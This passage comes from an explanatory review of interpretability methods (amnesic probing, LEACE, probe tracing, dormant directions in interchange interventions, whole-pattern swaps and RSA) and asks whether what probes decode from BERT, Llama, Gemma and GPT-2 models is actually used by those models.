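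Across the six features, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal. Six features are weak evidence about features in general, but the phrase boundary result alone shows that removing an easily decoded feature can have no visible effect.

The result for grammatical relations is harder to interpret. BERT's patterns have 768 dimensions, and removing 738 of them left little information of any kind, so removing the same number at random did almost as much damage. The group also gave the removed labels back to the model and retrained its output layer. This fully restored accuracy for the 12 parts of speech, but accuracy recovered only to 74% for grammatical relations, which suggests that the procedure had removed other information as well.

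A null result also applies only to the layer and task tested. When the word was hidden, removing information about phrase boundaries from the last layer lowered accuracy by about one point, but removing it from some middle layers lowered accuracy more. BERT may use this information only before the last layer. Linear removal also does not remove all of the information. When the group removed part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers and left the words visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy.

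*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) recommends more precise ways to remove a feature. Mean projection removes the directions in which the classes' average patterns differ, and LEACE equalises the averages while changing the patterns as little as possible. In two of three cases, the original method harmed the model less than removing random directions did. This didn't happen with either newer method.

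### Behind the score and behind the answer

Ying and colleagues tested whether the truth directions that probes can read from a model also affect its answers. They intervened on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B while it answered 1,024 factual questions, and measured the ratio of the correct answer's probability to a wrong answer's. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised the log of this ratio by 0.05 on average (about 5% in the ratio itself), while a direction shared by all kinds lowered it by 0.07 (about 7%), so neither had much effect on the answers. The shared direction may still be useful for detecting falsehoods, but the test provides no evidence that the model uses it to answer correctly.

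In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) traced which features in earlier layers contributed to a probe's score on a given prompt, using probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truth. To do this, they replaced part of each layer with a learned set of sparse features, similar to the latents of a sparse autoencoder. They also traced the features that contributed to the model's next token and compared the two sets.

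In Gemma 2 2B, removing the features that contributed only to the toxicity score lowered the average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Removing those that contributed only to the next token changed it every time but lowered the score only to 101.8. The separation was weaker for the truth score. Removing the features that contributed to that score lowered it from 41.9 to 29.8 and changed the next token 25% of the time. Removing the features common to both sets lowered it to 2.9 and changed the token 67% of the time. In a smaller Llama model, removing the features specific to the truth score had almost no effect on it.

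Palit and colleagues go too far in concluding that "knowing" and "saying" use separate mechanisms. They chose each set of features by excluding those that mattered to the other outcome, which made some separation likely from the start. Also, the next word of a neutral report about harassment may not depend on whether the quoted insult is toxic. Testing whether a model uses information about toxicity would require prompts where toxicity ought to affect the output, for example because the model normally refuses to continue toxic text.

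The tracing is more useful for showing what a probe has learned. The toxicity score depended heavily on two features in the first layer, one for insults about intelligence and one for expletives and slurs. The most informative feature behind the sentiment score responded equally to positive and negative film reviews, so it seemed to detect film reviews rather than opinions. The main feature behind the truth score responded to place names, and many of the false statements in the data put a city in the wrong country. A truth probe that relies on such a feature would be a poor choice for detecting lies about medicine.

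### When an intervention works through an unused direction

Makelov and colleagues showed that swapping a direction can change a model's answer even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. Suppose a layer has two units. Unit 1 is −2 for negative stories and 2 for positive ones, but no later layer reads it. Later layers read unit 2, but it is 0 for every story. The model's output therefore doesn't depend on valence at this layer.

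Suppose we swap the part along **v** = (1, 1)/√2 from a positive story, (2, 0), into a negative one, (−2, 0). The formula above adds (2, 2), which produces the pattern (0, 2). Unit 2 is now active and changes the output. This happens because **v** combines the direction of unit 1, which varies with valence but doesn't affect the output, with that of unit 2, which affects the output but normally doesn't vary. Makelov and colleagues call the unit 2 direction "dormant".

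A researcher who searches for the direction with the largest effect may well find a combination like this. Makelov and colleagues found one in a language model completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". The direction seemed to encode the positions of the names, but it was in a part of the model that contributed very little to the task, according to an earlier analysis. They argue that such directions are probably common.

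Wu and colleagues dispute this interpretation. Makelov and colleagues also give an equivalent description in which the pathway is not dormant. In the example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) both vary with valence and affect the output, but their effects cancel out. If a network computed two opposing signals, a swap that isolated one of them would detect a real signal. Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain every layer where such directions appear. But they don't reject the method. In the same task, they found another direction for the names' positions and confirmed its role with further experiments on the mechanism. They also consider swaps in the residual stream less prone to the problem.

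Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose also swapping the whole pattern as a simple check. In the example, replacing (−2, 0) with (2, 0) leaves unit 2 at 0 and the output unchanged. They prove that the effects of perpendicular parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole. Here, swapping along (1, 1)/√2 changes unit 2 by 2 and swapping along (1, −1)/√2 changes it by −2, for a total of 0. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest of the pattern changes the output in the opposite direction.

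In published results, swapping one learned direction often has a larger effect than swapping the whole pattern. On one benchmark, the effect was typically two to three times as large for directions learned with a popular method. Tanyel and Ayvaz examined the last pattern before the output, where swapping everything has exactly the same effect as replacing the prompt. In a small model reading film reviews, swapping one learned direction moved the prediction three times as far as replacing the prompt did.

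The training objective explained most of the excess. Under the usual objective, a direction scores better the further it pushes the output. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions to match the effect of replacing the prompt, the excess almost disappeared in all fourteen models they tested. Directions from ordinary probes don't have this bias, because they aren't selected for their effect on the output. They could still include a dormant part by chance, so the whole-pattern swap is a sensible comparison for them too.

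### Can RSA show what a model uses?

Researchers have used RSA on language models to compare layers and models, and to test linguistic hypotheses such as which noun a verb's pattern reflects. Belinkov also cites work that used RSA to test whether distances between sentence patterns follow the sentences' full grammatical trees. These studies describe how the patterns are arranged but, like probing studies, they don't show that the model's behaviour depends on the patterns.

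RSA has no standard intervention of its own because it doesn't produce a direction to remove or swap. If a theory consists of named features, a researcher can find a direction for each, remove it and see which behaviour changes. In the four-story system, removing valence changes the squared distances from 4, 16 and 20 to 4, 0 and 4. But finding the direction requires a probe or a difference of means, so this is the same test as before. A theory that predicts only distances, such as a matrix of people's similarity judgments, offers no obvious direction to change.

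Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, combine interventions with a different measure of similarity to test whether two models solve a task with the same algorithm. The measure is based on how well a linear transformation can turn one model's patterns into another's. They make variants of each model by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task, then check whether a variant's patterns are closer to those of its original than to those of the other model. The score is 1 if both are equally likely to be closer, and 0 if the original is always closer.

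They tried this on small networks they had built to check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sorted the list and two counted its entries. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. For sentences like the one about John and Mary, earlier studies had found that models in the GPT-2 family use one mechanism and models in the Pythia family use another. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them.

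RSA comparisons can depend on details that don't matter for the task. The interventions prevent that here, but the researcher must already know which parts matter and can't tell from a high score which features the shared algorithm uses. To show that a model relies on valence, the researcher still has to change valence in its activations and see whether its answers change.
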